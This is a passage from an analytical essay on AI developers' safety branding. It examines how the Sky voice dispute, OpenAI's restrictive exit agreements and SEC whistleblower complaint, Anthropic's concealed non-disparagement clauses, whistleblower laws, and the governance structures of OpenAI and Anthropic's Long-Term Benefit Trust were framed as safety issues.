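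OpenAI has a partial defence, since it had stated a belief about good practice rather than promised to follow a procedure, and its post was mainly about people using cloned voices to impersonate others, especially in an election year. Sky was the natural voice of an actress who had agreed to the work. OpenAI's precautions for GPT-4o reflect the same concern about impersonation. During testing, the model had occasionally imitated the voice of the person talking to it. According to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Can Finish Thoughts, Imitate Voices Without Permission*, OpenAI therefore restricted the model to preset voices and built a detector to block any others. Such a detector protects users from unauthorised copies of their own voices, but it cannot catch a preset voice that sounds like a film star.

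The no-go list is still a better reason to link the dispute to safety than anything Marcus or Cannistra offers, because anyone can compare OpenAI's words with its product. Marcus and Warzel do not mention the list, and critics who wanted to question OpenAI's trustworthiness mostly cited Altman's reputation instead.

### The week the safety team lost its leaders

On 14 May 2024, the day after the demonstration, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, announced that he was leaving. He and Jan Leike led the superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. The company had promised the team 20% of its computing power. Leike resigned too, and on 17 May he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).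 OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining members. The restrictive exit agreements came to light that weekend, and Johansson released her statement on the Monday.

Anyone who trusted OpenAI less by the end of May therefore had several possible reasons. The departures were by far the most directly relevant to safety, because the people responsible for the safety work were describing how OpenAI had treated it. Lawfare concluded from the departures that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously, citing Leike's complaint that his team had been "struggling for compute" despite the company's promise.

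Departures from OpenAI continued after the argument over Sky died down. Fortune (2024) reported that the researchers who had left by late August included the co-founder John Schulman, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned in April, before the demonstration. A fall in trust over the whole of 2024 would therefore be even harder to attribute to the dispute over the voice.

Casey Newton, a technology journalist, links the voice dispute to safety most plainly. In Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice*, he moves from Johansson to Sutskever, the exit agreements and Leike, and concludes that OpenAI has cared about "winning at all costs" since Altman's return. Near the end he asks, "And why bother with superalignment, when there's winning to do?" He then asks why anyone would bother getting an actress's permission.

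Newton uses the voice dispute to criticize OpenAI's commitment to its safety mission, but he has better evidence. OpenAI had disbanded a safety team, and a leader of that team had said products came first. Newton had already inferred OpenAI's priorities from this, and the dispute gave him a vivid example. Without the departures, the dispute would show only that the company had treated an actress badly, and his line about superalignment would make little sense. He even suggests that Johansson's experience may not have been the most important thing to happen at OpenAI that week.

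Marcus's essay is a clearer example because he does not rely on the departures. But he already thought Altman was untrustworthy and listed earlier examples, so the dispute may not have changed his mind.

Newton also reports an estimate that revenue from OpenAI's mobile app rose 22% on the day of the demonstration. The increase shows that customers liked the product, but not that they were indifferent to the scandal, because Johansson did not speak publicly until a week later.

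### The voice in Google's podcasts

Google, which does not market itself mainly on being more careful than its rivals, has since faced a similar accusation. David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, sued the company in January 2026 over the male voice in NotebookLM, a tool that turns documents into podcast-style conversations. In his complaint, *Greene v. Google* (2026), he accuses Google of "deliberate acts of theft" and of violating his right of publicity, the right to control the commercial use of his identity.

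Google calls the allegations baseless and says the voice comes from a professional actor whom it paid. As with Sky, people can hear a resemblance more easily than they can prove it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice* (2026) reports that a forensic firm's software gave a confidence rating of 53% to 60% that Google had used Greene's voice to train the model, which the firm considers relatively high for a comparison between a person and an artificial voice. But some listeners had guessed that the voice belonged to other podcasters, including Leo Laporte.

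Google tried to have a federal court treat Greene's lawsuit as a copyright case, much as Anthropic did with Reddit's, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in July. In *Greene v Google LLC et al REMAND order* (2026), the judge reasoned that Greene was suing over the likeness of him that Google's AI produces, not over what the company had copied. According to Coats (2026), in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, a California judge has since rejected Google's argument that Greene's allegations would not amount to a valid claim even if true, though Greene still has to prove them.

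None of the people The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes mentions Google's safety claims. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, asks how closely a voice must resemble a real one and whether ordinary listeners would recognise Greene. Mike Pesca, a former colleague, is annoyed that Google used what he takes to be Greene's voice for shallow banter. Greene, who says he is not "some crazy anti-AI activist", comes closest to the subject of safety when he worries that the tool could lend credibility to conspiracy theories. But he is objecting to what people might do with the product, not accusing Google of falsely promising to be careful.

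Other complaints about voices at large developers have been similarly commercial. Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta, alleging that the companies used their voices to develop AI and other voice technology. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported that both companies were asking federal judges in August to dismiss those suits. In November, an investor in Google's parent company, Alphabet, sued its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and 12 others. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the investor connects $169.6 billion of share buybacks to legal risks over copyright and voice data that were allegedly never disclosed to shareholders. This complaint does concern candour, but with shareholders about legal exposure.

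The contrast with OpenAI is what one would expect if a safety brand leads critics to treat other scandals as safety failures, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to show that it does. Johansson is far more famous than Greene, and Google did not lose the leaders of a safety team in the week he sued. Altman's part in the Sky dispute matters at least as much. He had asked Johansson twice to provide a voice and had posted the title of her film, and OpenAI's board had already accused him of not being candid. Greene's supporters had no comparable story about Pichai, so they had much less material for arguing that the company had lied about a voice and therefore could not be trusted with the dangers of AI.

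## Why did restrictive exit agreements reach the safety brand so directly?

Critics could connect the exit agreements to dangerous models more directly than they could the Sky voice, because OpenAI's ban on criticism covered former employees who had worked on safety. Critics of the Sky voice mostly had to argue from Altman's character or honesty to make that connection. Anthropic used a milder version of the agreements, and when it ended the practice, it said publicly that the clauses conflicted with its mission.

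### How OpenAI got people to sign

The journalist Kelsey Piper broke the story in Vox on 17 May 2024. In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted, she described an agreement that forbade former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity.

Many start-ups pay a large part of their staff's compensation in equity, a share in the ownership of the company. Equity vests in stages, and employees think of vested equity as wages already earned. A contract normally requires each side to give something. According to Piper's follow-up article in Vox (2024), in return for lifelong silence, OpenAI let employees keep equity they already had.

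Piper based the follow-up on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Under the founding papers of the company that held staff equity, departing employees would lose their vested equity unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A release is ordinarily a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's exit papers also contained the ban on criticism. In two cases Piper reviewed, the offer expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to study the papers, a company representative insisted on the deadline. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that refusing to sign "could impact your equity".

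Most people signed. When one man refused and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that he could lose his equity and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can sell their shares for cash. Shares he could not sell would be of little use to him, so the new threat put nearly as much pressure on him as the old one. It also let OpenAI say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

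Non-disparagement agreements are common in other industries, but enforcing them by threatening vested equity is not. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Piper that the threat was "egregious and unusual". Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign.

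### An apology and some signatures

Altman apologised the day after Piper's first article. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints his post, in which he wrote that the company had never clawed back vested equity and should never have had a provision for doing so. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

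The leaked documents made these accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to agree to a release within 60 days or lose his vested units, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the secrecy agreement. Altman had signed the founding papers of the equity company in April 2023. One clause let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". OpenAI did not respond when Piper asked whether this contradicted Altman's apology.

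Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know about the clauses. His signature doesn't prove that, because chief executives sign long legal papers they haven't read. It shows that he was responsible for the clauses, not that he understood them or remembered them a year later. Still, somebody at OpenAI understood them well enough to quote them at departing staff that spring.

What Altman knew has remained in question. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2025, and that one of them, Todor Markov, added a declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the practice. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, so his claim calls for some caution. But critics who make the honesty argument have better evidence here than they had in the voice dispute, because they can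 compare a specific denial with dated, signed documents.

OpenAI went further than Altman's apology by removing the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clauses they had signed, unless the company had promised not to disparage them in return. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated such a mutual promise, so the exception may have left some of the best-informed former employees bound. Piper also wanted a commitment that nobody would lose access to tender offers for criticising the company. OpenAI replied that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they now worked, but this did not fully settle what would happen to someone who refused to sign or who spoke out.

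### What silence tells outsiders

Piper herself connected the agreements to safety. She asked how OpenAI could deserve public trust with such a powerful technology if its own staff risked financial punishment for criticising it. A source close to the company told her that documents meant to put "safe and beneficial AGI first" had instead created ways to retaliate against critics. Both criticisms use the oversight argument to turn an employment issue into a safety issue.

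The secrecy also changed what outsiders could infer from people who kept quiet. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is hiding a serious safety problem, and ten researchers who would know about it leave without complaint. If each would speak about a real problem half the time, their silence lowers that chance to about 0.1%. If a threat to their equity means each would speak only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 26%. These numbers are invented, and real colleagues influence one another, but any effective threat makes silence weaker evidence that there is no problem.

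Restrictive exit agreements also hurt a developer with nothing to hide, because outsiders can no longer take its former employees' silence as a sign that they have no complaints. Until May 2024, people outside OpenAI drew conclusions from quiet departures without knowing what former employees could lose by criticizing the company.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), signed by thirteen current and former AI employees, turned the oversight argument into a set of demands on 4 June. It starts from the fact that developers know much more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work. The companies have only weak duties to share this with governments and none to share it with the public, and they have financial reasons to avoid oversight. The signers argue that until governments supervise the companies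 effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower law helps little because it mostly protects reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks the signers fear are still legal.

They asked developers to accept four principles. A company should not ban criticism about risks or use a person's vested equity to punish it. It should set up an anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. It should let staff raise such concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets. And it should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

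Eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current employees all signed anonymously. But the letter is about the industry, and the signers never accuse OpenAI by name or base their argument on anyone's bad character.

The argument became more critical of OpenAI as politicians repeated it. In a letter to Altman, Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote that the employees had announced they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". No such sentence appears in the open letter. It demanded new rules at every developer, but Warren and Trahan presented it as a judgment on OpenAI. They also cited the exit clauses as part of a wider case that OpenAI put commercial success before safety.

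Journalists grouped the complaints more loosely. Fortune (2024) included OpenAI's treatment of former staff in a "laundry list of PR problems", along with Johansson's accusation and the company's failure to give its safety team the computing power it had promised. The list left readers to connect the items themselves, which was easy to do for the treatment of former staff and the unmet promise to the safety team.

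### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the dispute reached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. One or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked it to investigate whether the company's agreements had illegally kept workers from speaking about the risks of its technology, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Their lawyers summarised the alleged violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

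- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even where the agreements broke securities law.
- Employees gave up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

Of the allegations, the demand for prior consent matters most for safety. If the whistleblowers described the terms correctly, a worried engineer would have had to tell OpenAI what he meant to report before going to the government. That weakens the defence that he could go quietly to the government instead of criticising the company in public. The other allegations have less to do with dangerous models. The SEC protects people who report violations of securities law, such as misleading investors,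 and that protection does not obviously cover an engineer who fears a model could help someone build a weapon.

The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a secrecy clause, fine the company for each improper contract, and make it tell current and former staff about their rights. Stephen Kohn, who represented the whistleblowers, nevertheless presented the case as a safety issue: "You cannot build safe AGI in the dark." The SEC does not appear to have announced any outcome.

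The SEC still enforces its rule against impeding anyone from telling it about a possible violation. In May 2026 it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from blowing the whistle, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). Companies outside AI can therefore commit much the same wrong, though silence at a shoe retailer is much less likely to hide a danger to the public.

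Senators took up the complaint within weeks. In one letter, five of them, led by Brian Schatz, asked Altman about both employee agreements and safety testing, according to Whistleblower Network News. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how many times employees had asked it for permission to disclose information to federal authorities. He also cited a Washington Post report that staff had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a May launch date.

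Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, had been attacking secrecy agreements for a decade, including some at federal agencies and one in a case about uranium. He would probably have objected to OpenAI's agreements whatever the company claimed about safety, but the AI context added urgency. He treated the agreements as an obstacle to finding out whether OpenAI was testing its models properly. He did not infer that a company that bargained hard with its employees would also be careless with its technology.

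### Anthropic's concealed clauses

Anthropic came under scrutiny in early July 2024, after Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that it had also used non-disparagement agreements and hidden them with secrecy clauses. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, replied on the forum in a comment now collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. Jack Clark, another co-founder, confirmed that the reply was Anthropic's official position.

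McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied such agreements to vested equity. It had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, which offer departing staff extra pay, and in some contracts outside the United States. It had been removing the terms since 1 June, about two weeks after Piper's first article. People who had signed were now free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

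The financial pressure at Anthropic was therefore much weaker than at OpenAI. Someone who turned down a severance agreement would typically lose weeks or months of additional pay, not several years' savings. The ban on criticism and the confidentiality clause are also common in American severance templates, so a lawyer may have copied them in without anyone thinking about AI. But hidden agreements at Anthropic still made it harder for outsiders to interpret the silence of former staff, as they did at OpenAI, though on a smaller scale.

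The argument then turned to McCandlish's honesty. He had expressed regret that some earlier agreements were "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka replied that this looked like "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew of plainly forbade any mention. Neel Nanda, a former employee, confirmed that his own agreement had explicitly forbidden him to mention it, but said McCandlish might not have known. In a second comment, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement", which fell slightly short of the plain admission Habryka had wanted.

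Habryka had the stronger case on the facts, because "unclear" was the wrong word for at least one agreement. Whether it was a lie depends on what McCandlish knew, and the defence that he didn't know resembles the one Altman had offered in May. Anthropic had less excuse for being vague, because it had seen that defence go badly and had several weeks to read its own contracts before making an official statement.

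Nanda's case shows how the concealment worked. In June he signed the Right to Warn letter, a public protest against agreements that silence AI employees. The letter lists him as formerly of Anthropic, but the company seems to have released him from his own agreement only in July. When he signed, that agreement still barred him from disclosing that it existed.

He also asked whether Anthropic intended to keep enforcing the old agreements on every subject except safety. The company released him from his agreement entirely, but said it would continue to honour mutual ones. Under an exception for safety alone, a former employee who thought Anthropic's leaders were dishonest about money, for example, would have had to decide whether that was a safety concern, and would have risked a legal dispute by deciding wrongly. Critics and defenders of safety brands disagree about this question, and it would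 have been strange to make former employees settle it at their own legal risk.

Anthropic had itself connected these clauses with its safety brand, so critics did not have to stretch the meaning of "safety" to do so. McCandlish wrote that even the narrow, routine use of such terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and he listed their removal with the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as departures from ordinary corporate practice. In his account, the clauses were a lapse in safety practice that Anthropic had found and corrected. Less charitable readers asked why the company had not spoken up when OpenAI's agreements became public, and the campaigner Mikhail Samin has since made the clauses part of a wider case against it.

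### Did the terms hide a danger?

The oversight argument is strongest if an agreement kept someone from disclosing a specific danger. But no former employee released from the terms seems to have revealed one that a non-disparagement clause had kept from the public.

The charges that did emerge were modest. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* looked for dramatic allegations in the interviews that accompanied the Right to Warn letter and found one specific complaint, from Kokotajlo. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, but Microsoft denied this at the time. OpenAI replied to the whistleblowers that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems".

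Platformer also suggested that the employees' claims were thin because other agreements still kept them from saying more. This is plausible, since a former engineer released from a non-disparagement clause can call OpenAI reckless, but a confidentiality clause can still stop him from publishing the test results that would prove it. OpenAI released people from their non-disparagement clauses, and the signers of the letter complained mainly about confidentiality. Kokotajlo's statements are much like what one would expect from a former employee who was free to criticise but not to give evidence.

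That explanation, however, would fit equally well if there had been nothing alarming to report. Developers also need some confidentiality. An engineer who published every detail of a model's dangerous abilities could help the people most likely to misuse them. The signers accepted that staff should use private channels first if adequate ones existed.

The best candidate for a suppressed disclosure is the rushed testing of GPT-4o that Grassley cited. OpenAI launched the model in May, and employees' accounts reached the public in July, after the company had dropped the non-disparagement clauses. But some of those who talked still worked at OpenAI, so exit terms did not yet apply to them, and two months is not long for a newspaper to find and check such a story. Grassley's summary does not show that an exit agreement caused the delay.

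Kokotajlo's experience is better evidence of deterrence. He refused to sign and spoke out, and OpenAI did not take his equity in the end. The threat may have been a bluff, but it could still deter anyone who believed it, and most of his colleagues signed. From what is known, the terms gave former employees a financial reason not to criticize OpenAI for several years, which is all the oversight argument requires. The claim that OpenAI used its contracts to hide a danger it knew about is a different accusation, and the available evidence does not support it.

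### Policies and laws since 2024

OpenAI was the first of the leading developers to publish an internal whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. In the first version, OpenAI (2024) told staff to report misconduct and any breach of law or company policy. In July 2025 a coalition of campaigners pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had still published no such policy. Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), a German member of the coalition, wrote that OpenAI had published its policy only after the revelations about its exit terms.

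Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, called the publication partial in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). A policy with this scope suits an employee who thinks the company has skipped a test it promised to run, but it is less obviously useful to one who thinks the promised tests are too weak, because nobody has broken a rule.

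In January 2026 OpenAI published a broader version of the policy, which OpenAI (2026) says protects employees' right to raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged it the most comprehensive among frontier developers. AIWI had reviewed the earlier policy and sent OpenAI recommendations, so it was partly assessing OpenAI's response to AIWI's own advice.

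A written policy is also easier to assess than the treatment of people who use it. Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom founded AIWI, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed that same January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and colleagues deciding whether to raise their own concerns probably can't either.

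Anthropic's record since 2024 looks calmer. In a review of developers' reporting cultures, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no publicly reported whistleblowing or retaliation cases at the company between summer and November 2025. The institute also credited it with endorsing SB 53, a California law on advanced AI with whistleblower protections. Yet The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws containing such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. A company can support one bill and oppose another, but its promise to welcome criticism is worth more if it also accepts a law it cannot revise by itself.

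SB 53 protects whistleblowers less than its supporters had hoped. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. Sayidali and colleagues object to the threshold for warnings about danger, which they put at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who fears that a model will injure twenty people would need to identify a broken rule to report or rely on another law for protection.

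The main federal proposal is closer to what the Right to Warn signers asked for. Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and his office cited AI companies' restrictive severance and secrecy agreements as a reason for it. The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. A worker who suffered retaliation could be reinstated and receive twice the lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, which still listed the bill in committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would provide nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors.

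A resignation in September 2026 showed how much one insider's criticism can matter. A researcher named Coxon left Anthropic after three years of work on training models there and at OpenAI, and posted a resignation letter that drew more than 100 million views within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the letter with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same safety legislation. If Coxon had left OpenAI three years earlier, he would have had to weigh publishing that letter against the risk of losing all the equity he had earned.

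## Are governance crises outside the safety domain at all?

Governance crises are the hardest cases to classify, because OpenAI and Anthropic both presented their unusual legal structures as safety measures. The cause and outcome of a boardroom fight can also fall in different domains. For example, directors might dismiss a chief executive for lying about money, lose the ensuing fight, and leave the company with nobody willing to refuse a release. It therefore helps to record what critics alleged in each crisis (self-dealing, dishonesty or danger) and, separately, whether the outcome changed who could delay or stop a model.

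### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors. It capped what they could earn and put the nonprofit's board in control of the company. The directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran the company.

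On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and had made its job harder. It gave no examples. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. They had a financial motive as well as loyalty, since a planned sale of staff shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned four days later, after heavy pressure from investors as well as staff, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

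OpenAI's board accused Sam Altman of dishonesty when it dismissed him. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive, said within days that it had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety, though many people had guessed that something OpenAI had built had frightened the directors. An outside law firm that finished its review in March 2024 similarly found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The new board had commissioned the review, and because OpenAI published only a summary, outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

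Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, gave a fuller account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies. She also said that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Of these complaints, only the last bears directly on whether the company's AI is dangerous. The complaint about the fund suggests a conflict of interest, though OpenAI said Altman had no financial interest in it.

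Toner's account and the review conflict less than they seem to. A board may decide that it can't supervise safety if the chief executive misinforms it, even if it doesn't fear any particular model. Directors who meet a few times a year know mostly what managers tell them. If Toner is right about the safety processes, Altman weakened the body that was supposed to check him, and critics can argue this without guessing at his motive or character. If she is wrong, the dismissal itself was closer to an ordinary quarrel between a board and its chief executive.

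The result matters for safety on either view. Until that week, outsiders could believe that OpenAI's board would overrule the people running the business if it had to, but when the board tried, it failed. Investors and employees won without any votes on the board, because OpenAI could hardly operate without them.

The crisis shows that the board could not remove a popular chief executive on a charge it did not explain. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened if the board had tried to block a plainly dangerous model. If the directors had produced a failed safety test, employees might have backed them.

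### OpenAI's new structure

Two years later, in October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all of its directors.

In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer group Public Citizen urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. It argued that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, the month the nonprofit's board lost its fight with Altman. The complaint was about charity law, but a reader who had accepted nonprofit control as a safety precaution could also take it as a complaint about safety, because the precaution would not exist if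 the nonprofit had no real control.

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the final settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. A memorandum with California's attorney general gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The old charter made broad promises about safety, but a named committee with a written power is easier to hold to account.

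Aprill also sees it as a weakness that many of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board, and she thinks it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has taken some steps to address this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

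Under OpenAI's rules, though, an internal group advises on a model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the committee has to overrule that decision. Its members would face some of the same pressure as the directors did in 2023, but they would have the advantage of disputing one model rather than Altman's job.

The settlement may also change. Fortune (2026) reports that Fried, a Harvard professor who has studied both companies, would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it if the structure made a stock market listing difficult. "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants," he said. This is a prediction, not an account of misconduct. The financial negotiation would become a safety matter if OpenAI asked to weaken the committee, but safety would hardly come into it if the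 company asked only to simplify its share classes.

### Accusations of self-dealing

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival developer, xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of taking his donations for a charity and then turning it into a business that enriched its leaders. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted the finding.

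OpenAI therefore won without a decision on whether it had broken its founding promises, so neither the company nor its critics can cite the case as proof either way. The foundation still controlled the company when Stokel-Walker described the structure six months later, so the lawsuit did not change who could stop a model.

Musk has warned about dangerous AI for years, but the central claims in his lawsuit were about a charity's money and purpose. Twelve former OpenAI employees tied the dispute more clearly to safety in a 2025 brief, arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to the company's mission. Musk's commercial interest complicates any charge of hypocrisy, because a court order that badly weakened OpenAI would have helped his own company.

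While that case was before the jury, ten state attorneys general asked the SEC on 12 May to examine OpenAI's filings carefully when it goes public, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). Their accusation was narrower. They were worried about reported links between Altman's personal investments and companies that do business with OpenAI. State pension funds would probably become "forced buyers" of OpenAI shares, because many of them hold index funds, which must buy the stocks in their index.

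*Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*, from the West Virginia Attorney General's Office, quotes the attorneys general as writing that Altman had "a history of self-dealing". They wrote about retirement savings, fraud and full disclosure. They did not add the character argument, though they easily could have, that a man who mixes his own investments with his company's business should not control a dangerous technology. This fits the domain-match hypothesis, but only loosely, because officials who want a regulator to act usually stick to what it regulates, and the SEC protects investors and can't do much about model testing.

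### What Anthropic's trust controls

Anthropic links its governance to safety on the opening page of its share prospectus. It says its status as a public benefit corporation is consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. It also says it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help it balance its goals responsibly. The claim that a weak trust is a safety problem therefore follows from the company's own description of its governance.

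The trust has room for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms, and choose their own successors. It holds a single share, called Class T, that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors on Anthropic's board. If the managers wanted to release a model that the trustees thought dangerous, the trustees could replace those four directors, and the four replacements could outvote the other three directors.

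That is a slow way to stop a release. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that managers defer to the board on such a decision. OpenAI now has the clearer rule here, since its safety committee can halt a model's release without replacing anyone.

Doubts about the trust predate the prospectus. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on LessWrong, raises the possibility that anyone who read the trust's founding agreement would immediately see that the trust had no real power. The post argues that even if Anthropic's lawyers acted in good faith, a badly drafted agreement could easily leave the trust helpless, because it has the difficult job of resisting people with enormous financial incentives. The post also cites OpenAI as a warning that real power in an AI company may not match the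 documents.

In October 2026, shortly before Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public. The voting agreement might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways. loops wanted Anthropic to publish both, arguing that a company whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity should let the public see who controls it. Outsiders can't give Anthropic much credit for a safeguard whose terms they haven't seen, though the secrecy is not evidence that the terms are bad.

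The trust's record of choosing directors is also patchy. Kingston, a business ethics professor, wrote that it "kinda" elected a majority of the board. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given the trust's directors a majority. In May, Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the trust, resigned. According to loops, nobody had replaced him by early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

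The trust's majority had thus lasted about a month before one of its seats became vacant. Anthropic's prospectus allows for this, because it says the trust's directors will make up a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, which counts seats rather than people. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by appointing someone. Their delay suggests that they saw no urgent conflict with the founders, but trustees whose role as a safeguard depends on acting quickly in an emergency should not need five months to fill a vacancy.

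None of the four trustees who held seats in October is known mainly for work on AI safety. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Christiano was one of the first trustees, but he left in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's foundation board.

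Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees don't test models themselves and can hire experts, and people with long experience of government may resist pressure better than a technical researcher. But trustees have to recognise that a warning is serious before they act on it, and Bernanke's experience is more obviously useful in a dispute over the accounts than in one over whether a model is concealing its abilities.

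Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and he thinks their involvement could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

### One share for seven founders

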